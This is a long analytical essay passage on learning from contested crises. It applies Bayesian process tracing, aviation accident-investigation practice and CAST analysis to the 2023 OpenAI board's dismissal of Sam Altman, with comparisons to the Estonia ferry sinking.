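Official accounts can widen these disagreements. *The Long Shadow of Disaster* (Kofman Bos, Ullberg and 't Hart, 2005) describes the aftermath of a 1992 crash in which an Israeli cargo jet hit two blocks of flats in Amsterdam and killed 43 people. Officials said the jet had been carrying flowers and perfume, but two weeks later a resident found scraps of its freight papers that mentioned military ordnance. Residents and rescue workers later began to report illnesses, and many blamed the cargo. The city had won praise for its response, but it could not dispel the rumours. In terms of the example above,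 people now had good reason to lower the likelihood ratio of anything the officials said next. OpenAI invited a milder form of the same distrust by publishing only a summary of WilmerHale's findings.

### Thirty years of argument over the *Estonia*

The ferry *Estonia* sank in a Baltic storm on 28 September 1994, on its way from Tallinn to Stockholm, and 852 of the 989 people on board died. In 1997 a joint commission of Estonia, Finland and Sweden concluded that the locks on the bow door had failed and let the sea in. The German shipyard rejected the findings, and victims' families went to court over a theory that a bomb sank the ship, according to newspaper reports that Rerup and Zbaracki draw on. A group of German experts argued that small explosions were at least partly responsible, along with poor maintenance and mistakes by the crew, according to i-law.

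Rerup and Zbaracki used this history to criticise earlier theories of learning from rare events, which assumed that everyone wants valid knowledge and that this knowledge then spreads. They studied four parties and found that politics shaped what each one learned. They concluded that conflict is essential to effective learning.

One shipwreck is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. A history can show that people quarrelled and learned, but not that they would have learned less if they had quarrelled less. Events after 2020 provide a partial test, because one of the oldest disputes resumed with new evidence.

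In September 2020, a television documentary showed a hole four metres high in the starboard side of the wreck. The 1997 report had rejected the theory of a hole (Claims Journal, *3 Countries to Assess New Info About 1994 Ferry Sinking*, 2020). The three governments began a "preliminary assessment" to decide whether to formally reopen the investigation, and Finland and Sweden had to change their laws before anyone could work on the seabed around the wreck.

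*Final Report of Preliminary Assessment of New Findings on MV ESTONIA Accident* (Roosipuu, Rikson and Zachau, 2025) gives the results. Investigators took almost 45,000 photographs to build a three-dimensional model of the wreck, raised the bow ramp, tested samples of the hull and interviewed 68 survivors. The damage on the starboard side matched the ridge of bedrock that the ship had come to rest on, and the samples showed no sign of an explosion or a collision. Calculations also counted against a hole below the car deck as the cause, because such a hole would not have made the ship lean over so heavily at once. The bow had failed, as the commission said in 1997, and the investigators saw no need to reopen the case.

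They did correct some details. Water probably began to enter somewhat earlier than the commission had thought, and the ship followed a longer path after losing its bow visor, the hinged outer section of the bow. More importantly, investigators said in 2023 that the visor had construction flaws that inspectors had missed during certification, and that a proper examination would have kept the ship off the route, according to Reuters' *New probe into Estonia ferry sinking reveals construction flaws-officials* (2023). In their final view, the *Estonia* had not been seaworthy, as IIMS's *MV Estonia investigation closed as incident due to bow failure* reports.

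The people who said the wreck had a hole were right, but they were wrong about what it meant. Their persistence led to a far better survey of the wreck and drew more attention to the inspectors, so the conflict did help people learn. It was also slow and expensive, and for most of those years families had to live with theories of bombs and collisions that turned out to be false. According to Lloyd's List's *Estonia was a casualty of ‘organisational culture’ failings*, a Norwegian safety consultancy partly blames the official investigators, who it believes settled on their conclusions too early.

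The dispute over the *Estonia* could add to what people knew because the wreck was still there and the governments eventually let people examine it. The evidence about the OpenAI crisis consists of messages, memos and memories, mostly held by people with a stake in the argument. The public has seen Sutskever's memo and heard Murati's testimony because the dispute between Musk and Altman went to court, but the lawyers there asked about what would help their side win.

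## How can rival explanations be tested inside a single case?

The evidence from the trial can help people choose between explanations of the OpenAI crisis only if a single case can test an explanation. In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a standard guide to political science research, Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argued that a single observation cannot test a causal claim. The OpenAI crisis has this problem if we look only at its outcome, because many combinations of causes could have produced it.

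In 1975, after years of dismissing single case studies, the psychologist Donald Campbell suggested that a single case can contain many tests of an explanation. A good explanation predicts much more than the final outcome, and each prediction can fail. If the staff revolted because the directors would not explain themselves, employees should have asked for reasons and grown angrier as the silence went on. If they revolted because Microsoft had offered them jobs, the threat to leave should have come after the offer.

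King and colleagues' objection holds for a researcher who knows only how the week ended. But they agreed that one case can contain many observations, and a researcher who also has the memo, the messages and the depositions can use them to test rival explanations.

### Four tests

Process tracing means testing rival explanations of one case against detailed evidence of how it unfolded. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera had described in 1997. The tests differ in whether an explanation must pass to survive, and whether passing is enough to establish it. Suppose a roast has vanished from the kitchen table and the family suspects the dog.

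| Test | Evidence the family looks for | If they find it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The dog has stolen food before. | The dog looks slightly more guilty. | The dog looks slightly less guilty. |
| Hoop | The dog was in the house at the time. | The dog is still a suspect. | The dog is innocent. |
| Smoking gun | The string from the roast is in the dog's basket. | The dog almost certainly did it. | The dog looks a little less guilty. |
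| Doubly decisive | A film of the whole afternoon shows the dog taking the roast. | The dog did it, and nobody else did. | The dog is innocent. |

Doubly decisive evidence is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a website for people who assess public programmes. The other tests are often weaker than their names suggest. Mahoney, another political scientist, points out that hoop tests and smoking guns become straws in the wind when there is serious doubt about the evidence. If a neighbour only thinks she saw the dog in the garden, the dog has not clearly failed its hoop test.

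At OpenAI, most of the explanations pass their hoop tests. Microsoft's offer could have caused the staff's threat to leave only if it came first, and it did. The directors also knew of a safety problem before the dismissal, as they must have if a dispute over safety caused it. A smoking gun for the safety explanation would be a private message in which the directors agreed to remove Altman to stop a particular release. No such message seems to have become public, but that counts only slightly against the explanation, because Sutskever sent his memo in a self-deleting email and the directors may have been equally careful.

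### Weighing the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four tests because evidence can have any strength. They cite a published example of a smoking gun in which the evidence had a 20 per cent chance of appearing if the explanation was right and 5 per cent if it was wrong. That is a likelihood ratio of only 4, which is too weak to count as a smoking gun. Their own method has five steps.

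1. *Write rival explanations that exclude each other.* "It was not about safety" is too vague to be a rival, because it covers everything from dishonesty to a personal grudge.
2. *Give each explanation a prior.* Equal priors are a reasonable choice for someone with no strong reason to favour one, and it helps to try several.
3. *Find the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence.* Imagine that one explanation is true and ask how surprising the evidence would be. Do the same for its rival, then divide one probability by the other.
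4. *Convert each ratio to decibels.* The formula is 10 × log₁₀(ratio), so a ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels and a ratio of 10 is exactly 10. Evidence that favours the rival gets a negative number.
5. *Add the decibels.* Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios. The total shows how far the evidence should move the prior odds.

Fairfield and Charman chose decibels because people judge the strength of evidence, like the loudness of a sound, more easily on a logarithmic scale. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive.

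The method has been tried on Fairfield's earlier study of Chile, where the right-wing opposition accepted the abolition of a tax break for the rich in 2005. Fairfield argues that the opposition accepted it because the president had publicly challenged them over inequality during an election campaign. Members of the governing coalition told her that they had considered abolishing the tax break several times before, but had always given up because they expected the right to resist.

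One rival explanation is that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus. The same institutions had failed to produce agreement on every earlier occasion, so Fairfield and Charman give the interviews 30 decibels in favour of the president's appeal over this rival. Another rival is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005. If that is true, earlier resistance is to be expected, so they give the same interviews only 3 decibels against this rival. The strength of a piece of evidence therefore depends on the rival it is tested against, and anyone who calls evidence strong should name that rival.

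### Witnesses with something to gain

Most of the evidence about OpenAI comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Fairfield and Charman treat the fact that a witness *said* something as the evidence, and ask how likely the statement would be under each explanation. They think scoring each witness for reliability cannot work, because a witness's reasons to mislead depend on which explanation is true.

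In one example, a president's adviser says that the legislature passed a pension reform because the president persuaded the public. The adviser has every reason to say this if it is true, but also has a strong reason to say it if the president's staff bribed the legislators. The interview is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, even if the adviser is usually honest.

The same reasoning applies to Altman's denial that he tried to deceive the board. An honest chief executive would almost certainly deny it, say with 99 per cent probability. A dishonest one facing removal by a court would probably deny it too, say with 90 per cent probability. The denial is therefore only 1.1 times as likely if he is honest, and someone who began with a 50 per cent belief in his honesty should move only to about 52 per cent. The denial may still be true, but it is weak evidence because nearly everyone in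 his position would have made it.

Sutskever's admission that he did not check parts of his memo deserves more weight. Suppose 50 per cent of witnesses who had not checked would admit it, and 5 per cent of those who had checked would say they had not. The admission is then 10 times as likely if he had not checked, which raises a 50 per cent belief that he had not checked to 91 per cent. The 5 per cent allows for faulty memory and for Sutskever's stake in OpenAI, whose lawyers welcomed the admission.

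### Why did the directors remove Altman?

As people usually state them, the two main explanations overlap because someone can be dishonest about safety. One way to separate them is to ask what the directors would have done about a different chief executive.

- *Safety and speed.* The directors wanted OpenAI to be more cautious, and would have removed Altman even if he had told them everything.
- *Candour.* The directors no longer believed what Altman told them, and would have kept an honest chief executive who moved just as fast.

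The ratios below are illustrative. They show how the method works and are not measurements of anything.

| Evidence | Ratio, candour to safety | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement accused Altman of poor candour and gave no safety reason. | 2 to 1 | +3.0 |
| Sutskever's memo began with "a consistent pattern of lying". | 5 to 1 | +7.0 |
| Murati testified that Altman misled her about a safety review. | 1 to 1 | 0 |
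| Toner testified to a pattern involving honesty and resistance to oversight. | 3 to 2 | +1.8 |
| The directors were troubled by a test of GPT-4 in India. | 1 to 2 | −3.0 |
| **Total** | **7.5 to 1** | **+8.8** |

The announcement is modest evidence that the directors removed Altman because they thought he was dishonest, rather than because they disagreed with him about safety. If they had only disagreed about safety, they could have said so and avoided the legally riskier accusation of dishonesty. But they may have wanted a reason that would sound less like a quarrel over the company's direction.

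The memo gets the highest ratio because Sutskever wrote it before the dismissal for three readers and tried to keep it from anyone else, so he was not trying to influence the public. If safety had been the directors' main concern, the memo they asked for would probably have opened with it.

Murati's testimony does not help separate the two explanations. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she said Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model, which is a complaint about both candour and safety. The directors had also already read a version of this complaint in the memo.

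Toner's testimony that the dismissal was over honesty is somewhat more convincing because she has since campaigned for AI regulation, and a dismissal over safety would have suited her argument better. But she had also put her name to the original announcement and would have looked foolish contradicting it, so her testimony is only weak evidence for honesty over safety as the explanation.

The best evidence for the safety explanation is the test in India. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the release of GPT-4 there as one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft had run the test without approval from a safety committee it shared with OpenAI. But Altman had also failed to tell the board about the test, so even this evidence only modestly favours the safety explanation.

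With equal priors, odds of 7.5 to 1 give the candour explanation a probability of 88 per cent, but that figure depends heavily on the choices used to calculate it.

| Change | Probability of the candour explanation |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| The memo's ratio is 2 to 1 instead of 5 to 1 | 75% |
| The reader begins 80 per cent sure that the reason was safety | 65% |
| Both changes | 43% |

A reader can therefore still favour the safety explanation, but only if they started out fairly sure of it and think the memo is weak evidence. The total, 8.8 decibels, is also far below the 30 that Fairfield and Charman consider decisive.

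### Counting one witness twice

The number of people who criticised Altman may not justify adding a sixth and seventh item of evidence. Musk's lawyer listed four accusers at the trial: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Suppose the question is now whether Altman deceived his colleagues, and each accusation is four times as likely if he did. If the accusations were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give 256 to 1, or a probability of 99.6 per cent with equal priors.

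Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant who tells a researcher in December the same story that a newspaper printed in May. The informant may have read the article, so the ratio for the informant's account should reflect how surprising that account is to someone who already knows the newspaper story.

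Murati provided most or all of the memo's screenshots, and Sutskever testified that he "fully believed" what she told him, so he would probably have put her claims in the memo whether or not they were true. If he would have included 90 per cent of her true claims and 80 per cent of her false ones, the memo's ratio for claims he took from her would be about 1.1 instead of 4.

| Evidence | Sutskever judged independently | Sutskever relied on Murati |
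|---|---|---|
| Murati's accusation | 4 | 4 |
| The same accusation in Sutskever's memo | 4 | 1.125 |
| Combined odds | 16 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Probability, with equal priors | 94% | 82% |

The directors are not fully independent witnesses either. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever supplied the documentation behind the decision. But one accusation against Altman doesn't depend on Murati's screenshots. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the shared safety committee had approved three controversial changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Investigators could also check this accusation against the committee's records, which would help more than hearing from a fifth witness.

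Double counting matters much less for explaining the dismissal. The memo is good evidence of what worried the directors even if every story in it came from Murati and some were wrong, because a board can dismiss someone over a false report it believes. So the evidence can support the candour explanation fairly strongly while giving weaker support to the claim that Altman lied.

### Why did the removal fail?

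Three things may have defeated the board: the staff's financial stake in the company, the directors' silence about their reasons, and Microsoft's offer of jobs. All three were present, so accepting one as a cause does not rule out the others. They become rival explanations if one asks which single change would have helped the directors most. The possible changes are employees with no shares, a full explanation from the directors on the first evening, and a partner that stayed neutral.

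When there are more than two explanations, it is convenient to choose one as a baseline and compare each of the others with it. The baseline in this table is the financial stake, and the ratios are illustrative.

| Evidence | Silence, compared with stake | Microsoft, compared with stake |
|---|---|---|
| Murati testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
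| Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them. | 5 to 4 | 5 to 4 |
| Sutskever testified that he signed the staff letter to save the company. | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| Executives warned over the weekend that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| The staff threatened to move to Microsoft only after it had made its offer. | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| **Combined odds** | **3.75 to 1** | **2.8 to 1** |

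If the three explanations start out equally likely, their odds are 3.75 to 2.8 to 1. Dividing each number by the total of about 7.6 gives probabilities of 50 per cent for silence, 37 per cent for Microsoft's offer and 13 per cent for the financial stake.

Nadella's testimony gets the same ratio in both columns because of his interests. If silence decided the outcome, he was describing what happened. If Microsoft's offer decided it, he had a good reason to draw attention to the directors' mistakes. Altman also complained at the trial that the board gave little justification for removing him (Quartz, 2026). His complaint would add almost nothing to the table, since everyone agrees that the directors said little and the disagreement is about whether saying more would have helped.

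Sutskever's statement counts slightly against the financial explanation. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he testified he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition, he also said he had not been worried about losing his shares. But few people would admit under oath that they had acted for money, so a higher ratio would be hard to justify. One founder's motives may also differ from those of several hundred employees.

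The ranking depends on how much weight Murati's testimony is given. She has good reason to stress that she asked for a justification, because it explains why she first helped the directors and then worked against them. A sceptic could therefore reduce the ratio for her testimony from 2 to 1 to an uninformative 1 to 1. Silence would then fall to 33 per cent and Microsoft's offer would rise to 49. Since changing this one number reverses the order, the evidence does not show which of the two mattered more.

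Comparing employees could provide better evidence about the role of the financial stake. If money was decisive, employees with few shares, or with none they could sell, should have been slower to sign the letter. Nearly everyone signed, so comparing signers with refusers would reveal little, but the order of signing could still be informative.

### Are the numbers worth having?

*Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020) argues that supporters of this approach offer too little practical guidance and pay too little attention to what happens when researchers make mistakes.

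In a later exchange, Zaks tried the method on an invented murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. A witness saw Adam's car near the scene. Bertrand had receipts from a distant restaurant, but he had left a voicemail asking the victim to come to an office near the scene. Zaks gave three explanations equal prior probabilities: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim there for Adam to kill. Although no evidence connected the two men, the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability that they had worked together, a level of confidence that Zaks found frightening.

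The method did not prevent a bad conclusion in this example, but it made the questionable assumptions behind the 92 per cent easy to find. The car and the receipts are equally likely whether Adam acted alone or with Bertrand, so only the voicemail separates these explanations. Zaks assumed the voicemail was twelve times as likely if the men were working together. The equal priors also assume that a plot between two people with no known connection is as likely as a single killer. If the plot had started at a tenth of the probability of Adam acting alone, the odds in its favour would have been only 1.2 to 1.

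Fairfield and Charman concede much of the criticism. They agree that nobody can assign these probabilities without some arbitrariness, that numbers may make vague judgements look precise, and that giving a range only moves the problem. The method is also slow to learn and use. They found that a day or two of training was not enough, and their analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They expect the method to be most useful when people disagree, because it helps those people find the exact judgement they disagree about.

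Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, adds that researchers who explain a case without numbers have to make the same judgements, only less openly. This is a fair reply to the charge that the numbers are arbitrary, but a less convincing one to the charge that they create false confidence, because readers are more likely to remember "88 per cent" than the assumptions behind it.

### When the causes overlap

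Zaks also objects that real explanations seldom exclude each other. Scholars often claim only that some factor also mattered. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, answer that explanations can share causes and still be exclusive if each specifies how the causes worked. For example, the claim that greed and grievance both matter in rebellions is too vague to test, but one can test the claim that greedy leaders start rebellions only when their followers have serious grievances. This excludes the claim that grievance is enough by itself.

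The explanations of Altman's removal need the same treatment, because the earlier calculation left out a plausible one. The directors may have been both alarmed about safety and unable to trust what Altman told them about it, when neither problem alone would have led them to act. This combined explanation fits well with McCauley's testimony that the board could do its job only if the company's leaders kept it informed.

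Adding an explanation means starting again with new priors. Compared with safety alone, the combined explanation might have illustrative ratios of 2 for the announcement, 4 for the memo, 1 for Murati's testimony, 1.5 for Toner's and 1 for the test in India, which multiply to 12. The overall ratio for candour alone is still 7.5.

| Explanation | With equal priors | If the combined explanation starts half as likely as each of the others |
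|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 5% | 7% |
| Candour alone | 37% | 52% |
| Safety and candour together | 59% | 41% |

The combined explanation has a lower prior because it requires more to be true. Bennett and colleagues recommend starting with simple explanations and adding complicated ones only if the evidence suggests they would do significantly better. Here the evidence does not settle whether the complication is worthwhile. The candour explanation reached 88 per cent partly because the comparison left out its best competitor. The explanation based on safety alone does badly in both columns.

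The overlapping explanations of the board's defeat are harder to separate. The directors' silence may have encouraged Microsoft to make its offer, since Nadella could not find out why they had dismissed his main contact at OpenAI. In that case, an early explanation would have helped the directors partly by keeping Microsoft neutral, and it makes little sense to ask whether the silence or the offer mattered more. It would be more useful for a future board to know whether a fuller explanation could have kept Microsoft neutral, but no one has answered that in testimony.

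### Which early explanations gained, and which lost?

The explanation the directors gave on the first day gained the most support. In March 2025, six months before Sutskever's deposition, the blogger Zvi (2025) repeated in *OpenAI #12* a conclusion he had reached during the crisis, that Altman had tried to force out one board member by misleading others about what their colleagues had said. Later testimony largely supported Zvi's account of the directors' motives, although Altman still denies deceiving them.

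The explanation that the directors simply wanted to slow AI down lost the most support. This also weakens the claim that effective altruism caused the dismissal, because the movement was supposed to have influenced the directors through its fears about AI. The complaints began with Sutskever and Murati, neither of whom was known as a member of the movement. Effective altruism may still have influenced how seriously Toner and McCauley took a chief executive's dishonesty at a company building powerful AI, which is one form of the combined explanation.

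The view that the directors handled the dismissal badly also gained support, particularly from Sutskever, himself a director. But this does not show that their mistakes decided the outcome. The calculation for the board's defeat gives similar support to two explanations, the board's silence and Microsoft's offer.

Another early interpretation, that the staff letter was a vote of confidence in Altman, has become much less plausible because the two executives who had supplied the case against him both signed the letter. Each later said they had feared the company would collapse. Other employees may well have admired Altman, but we can't tell that from their signatures.

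The testimony has hardly changed the case for the financial explanation, because the lawyers had little reason to ask hundreds of ordinary employees why they signed. Toner and McCauley's argument that commercial pressure defeats self-governance depends partly on those employees' reasons. The financial explanation ranked last in the calculation because several pieces of evidence counted modestly against it, but none of them shows what most employees were thinking.

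## What does accident investigation offer, and where does it fall short?

After a plane crash, a public body is responsible for questioning everyone who might know something, and its only purpose is to prevent another crash. OpenAI's employees could explain why they signed the staff letter, but nobody has had the job of asking them all.

### How aviation investigates

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, maintains the annex. Under it, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

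Several other rules protect that aim. Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The investigation must also be separate from any court case about blame. This rule is now binding, but it was only a recommendation in 2008, when a paper for an ICAO meeting proposed the change. Investigators may not release witness statements for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Witnesses may withhold information if they expect a prosecutor to read their statements.

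The final report has separate parts for facts, analysis, conclusions and recommendations. The analysis may use only facts from the first part, so a reader who rejects the conclusions can still rely on the facts.

IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, gives the timetable for investigations. If an accident attracts unusual public attention, investigators should publish the established facts within thirty days. They later send a draft of the final report to the countries involved and append any comments they do not accept. They publish the final report within a year if possible, and otherwise describe their progress on each anniversary of the accident. If significant new evidence emerges later, they must reopen the case.

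On that timetable, the public would have had a written account of the established facts about OpenAI by mid-December 2023. The company did not hire WilmerHale until 8 December, and it had no duty to reopen the review when Sutskever and Murati testified.

Annex 13 also gives some protection against outcome bias. It defines a serious incident as one in which an accident was highly probable, and says the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Countries must investigate serious incidents involving all but the smallest aircraft. By the same reasoning, a board that nearly lost control of an AI company and then settled the matter quietly would deserve as much attention as OpenAI's.

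### Using the parties' knowledge

The people who know most about an aircraft often work for the company that built it, which may have a lot to lose from the findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) needs their help because it has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year. The NTSB's *The Party System* describes how the agency gets that help without letting these experts decide the outcome.

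The NTSB invites manufacturers, airlines and others to join an investigation as "parties", which may send technical experts but not lawyers. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy, and the reports go into a public file. The parties take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report, but they may submit proposed findings, which also become public. The board's members then debate the report at an open meeting, where the parties may not speak to them.

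*Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB by the research institute RAND, concluded that the party system, in which those involved in an accident help establish the facts, works well under most circumstances despite their conflicts of interest. Under that system, Altman, the old directors and Microsoft would all have checked the facts about November 2023 and published their own interpretations, but none of them would have written the conclusions. At OpenAI, directors who gained their seats through the settlement chose the investigators, received their findings and decided what to publish.

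### What happens to the recommendations

In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people on board. The NTSB found that a small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the plane's tail, so two parts unscrewed in flight. It recommended changes to the manufacturer's maintenance instructions. The manufacturer made them, and in April 2026 the NTSB marked three recommendations as closed, according to its *Safety Recommendations*.

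The NTSB has issued over 15,800 recommendations since 1967 and monitors each one until it closes, which usually takes several years. Under Annex 13, a country that receives a recommendation from another country's investigators must reply within ninety days and give reasons if it will not act.

The results are good but uneven. ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations* reports that recipients act favourably on more than 80 per cent of recommendations on average. But InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the aviation regulator over 25 years either ended in a response the NTSB judged unacceptable or were replaced with new ones after another crash. The NTSB issued 50 recommendations after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Six months after the recommendations, its chairwoman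 complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the problems (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

An investigator who cannot give orders can still achieve a lot, partly because everyone can see which advice the recipients have ignored. OpenAI's new board announced reforms in March 2024, but no outside body has the job of checking whether they work.

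### Investigating a system step by step

An investigator also needs a method for getting from the facts to the causes. One of the best known is CAST, which applies an accident model called STAMP to a past accident. Both come from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, whose *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) treats safety as a problem of control.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) summarises the model. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations, and operators constrain the technical process. Each level sends instructions down and receives information back. An accident happens when a necessary constraint is missing or unenforced, or when the information coming back is missing, wrong or late.

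MIT-(IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) lists the stages of a CAST analysis. With the recommendations at the end, they are as follows.

1. Define the system and the hazard.
2. State what the system must do to stay safe.
3. Draw the control structure, showing who controls whom.
4. Set out the events that led directly to the loss.
5. Examine the physical equipment.
6. Move up through the levels of control and explain what happened at each.
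7. Look for failures of coordination and communication between them.
8. Ask how the system had changed over time.
9. Recommend improvements.

Most of the work is in the sixth stage. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, analysts should record four things about each person or body: their safety responsibilities, the unsafe things they did, the circumstances that explain those acts, and what they misunderstood about the system. The aim is to explain why people acted as they did, rather than to decide who was at fault. Writing that the directors "should have consulted Microsoft" would not count as an explanation, because it leaves out why consulting nobody seemed a good idea to them.

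Analysts have used CAST to study more than machinery. *Cyber Safety* applies it to hackers' theft of customers' card details from the retailer TJX, and includes the company's management and its regulators in the control structure. A 2025 master's thesis by Braden Brower uses it to study suicides and substance abuse among sailors whose aircraft carrier was in a shipyard for years. Carnegie Mellon University's *CAST for AI Systems* (2025) applies it to incidents involving AI.

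### OpenAI as a control problem

Suppose the loss is that OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. To avoid that loss, the directors needed accurate information about the company and enough support to carry out a decision. The control structure then looks like this.

| Who | Had power over | By means of | Relied for information on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directors | Altman | Their right to dismiss him | Altman, and later Sutskever and Murati |
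| Altman | Managers and staff | His authority as chief executive | His managers |
| The staff | In practice, the directors | A threat to leave together | A brief announcement and their colleagues |
| Microsoft | In practice, the directors | Its money and its offer of jobs | Altman, its main contact |

The first two rows match the company's formal structure. The last two show power that nobody had written into the bylaws.

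The next table lists the main actions of that week. The last column is partly inference, since people seldom fully explain their reasons.

| Action | What the person or group knew | Why it could seem sensible |
|---|---|---|
| The directors gave Altman no warning. | They had Sutskever's memo and expected a smooth transition. | Sutskever believed Altman would put a stop to the discussions. |
| They gave the public no example of dishonesty. | Their best evidence came from a serving executive. | An example could have led to a lawsuit and exposed her. |
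| Murati worked to bring Altman back. | Senior colleagues had already resigned. | She thought the company would fall apart. |
| Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the staff. | It could not get clear answers from the directors. | The offer would save part of what its $13 billion had paid for. |
| Employees signed the letter. | They had seen no evidence against Altman, and had jobs waiting. | Signing carried little risk and might save the company. |

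Altman's dealings with the board are harder to include because he and the directors disagree about what he did. An analyst could still ask why a chief executive might tell the board too little. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, for example, so Altman may not have thought its release was important enough to mention. That would fit his talk of misunderstandings but would not explain the false statements that Toner and Murati describe.

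The analysis draws attention to poor communication in several places. The directors depended on Altman for news of the company, and largely on Murati for evidence about Altman. Microsoft and the staff had no good source for the directors' reasons. Replacing any of these people would not have fixed these problems, so a CAST analyst would probably recommend regular meetings between directors and senior managers without the chief executive, and a plan for explaining a dismissal to staff and partners.

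The eighth stage brings in earlier changes that a study of five days in November would leave out. The directors' legal powers had changed little since 2019, but Microsoft had invested billions, employees had valuable shares to sell, and several directors had left without being replaced. The board's real power may therefore have been shrinking for years without anyone deciding to reduce it.

But CAST does not determine which loss an analyst should start from. An investor might define the loss as the near-destruction of a valuable company, and then look for constraints on the directors. An analyst who defined the loss differently could use the method equally well and recommend opposite reforms.

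### How far do analysts agree?

Analysts of the same accident may find different causes. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares four published analyses of the *Sewol*, a South Korean ferry that sank in 2014, killing 304 people, most of them schoolchildren. Two of the analyses used STAMP and two used AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, according to *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019). In an AcciMap, the analyst arranges contributing factors by level, from government at the top to equipment at the bottom, and draws arrows to show which led to which.

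| Comparison | Overlap in causes |
|---|---|
| The two STAMP studies | 65% |
| The two AcciMap studies | 38% |
| STAMP studies with AcciMap studies | As low as 8% |

So a STAMP study and an AcciMap study might have only about one cause in twelve in common. The STAMP studies also made a wider range of recommendations, aimed at several levels, while the AcciMap studies mostly recommended changes to the system as a whole. Filho and colleagues attribute the better agreement between the STAMP studies to the method's more structured procedure, although with only two studies per method, the difference could have come from the people involved.

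A larger test gives some support to that view. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024) had 30 expert analysts spend a total of 180 hours applying AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet. Agreement between analysts was weak to moderate for every method, but significantly higher among those who used CAST. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the methods in how consistent analysts were with their own earlier work.

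Analysts who agree can still all be wrong, so a companion study, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), compared results from the same three methods with an expert's analysis. The results from all three matched the expert's moderately well, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. The test is hard to interpret because the expert may have been wrong. But if CAST were a dependable way of finding causes, trained users should have come closer to the expert's analysis.

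These results are a good reason to treat any single analysis of OpenAI, including the one above, as one analyst's reading. It would be better to give the same documents to several analysts working separately and compare their lists of causes. Causes that most of them find would deserve more confidence, though they would probably all miss anything the documents leave out. Disagreements would also be useful, because each analyst could explain why they included a cause that others left out.

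### Finding what you look for

In 2009, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel suggested one reason for such differences after examining a number of investigation manuals. Every manual contains assumptions about how accidents happen, and the causes that investigators find reflect those assumptions. Lundberg and his colleagues called this What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find. They added that the causes an investigation names usually become the things to fix, so any cause the manual leaves out is likely to go unfixed.

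Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, found a similar pattern in practice. They studied all 35 reports on railway accidents that three Scandinavian investigation boards issued in 2008 and 2009, leaving out trams, subways and thematic reports. Most of the causes in these reports concerned equipment, physical processes and the actions of individual staff. Company management, regulators and government received much less attention. In interviews, investigators said that reports tended to emphasise whatever their authors knew most about.

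An investigator also has to decide when to stop, since one can always ask why a cause arose. Cedergren and Petersen cite Rasmussen, who thought people usually stop at one of three points: when the information runs out, when they reach something familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix. The explanation that OpenAI's directors were inexperienced meets the last two conditions, because inexperience is a familiar failing and the remedy is to appoint experienced directors. An investigator who stops there never asks why several board seats were empty, or why the company's leaders had not filled them.

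A law firm is likely to look for breaches of duty, and WilmerHale's best-known finding is about whether Altman's conduct required the board to dismiss him. An organisational sociologist working from the same documents might have written mainly about how information reached the directors.

### Three explanations of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Within five months, a commission appointed by President Reagan and led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, found that a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape.

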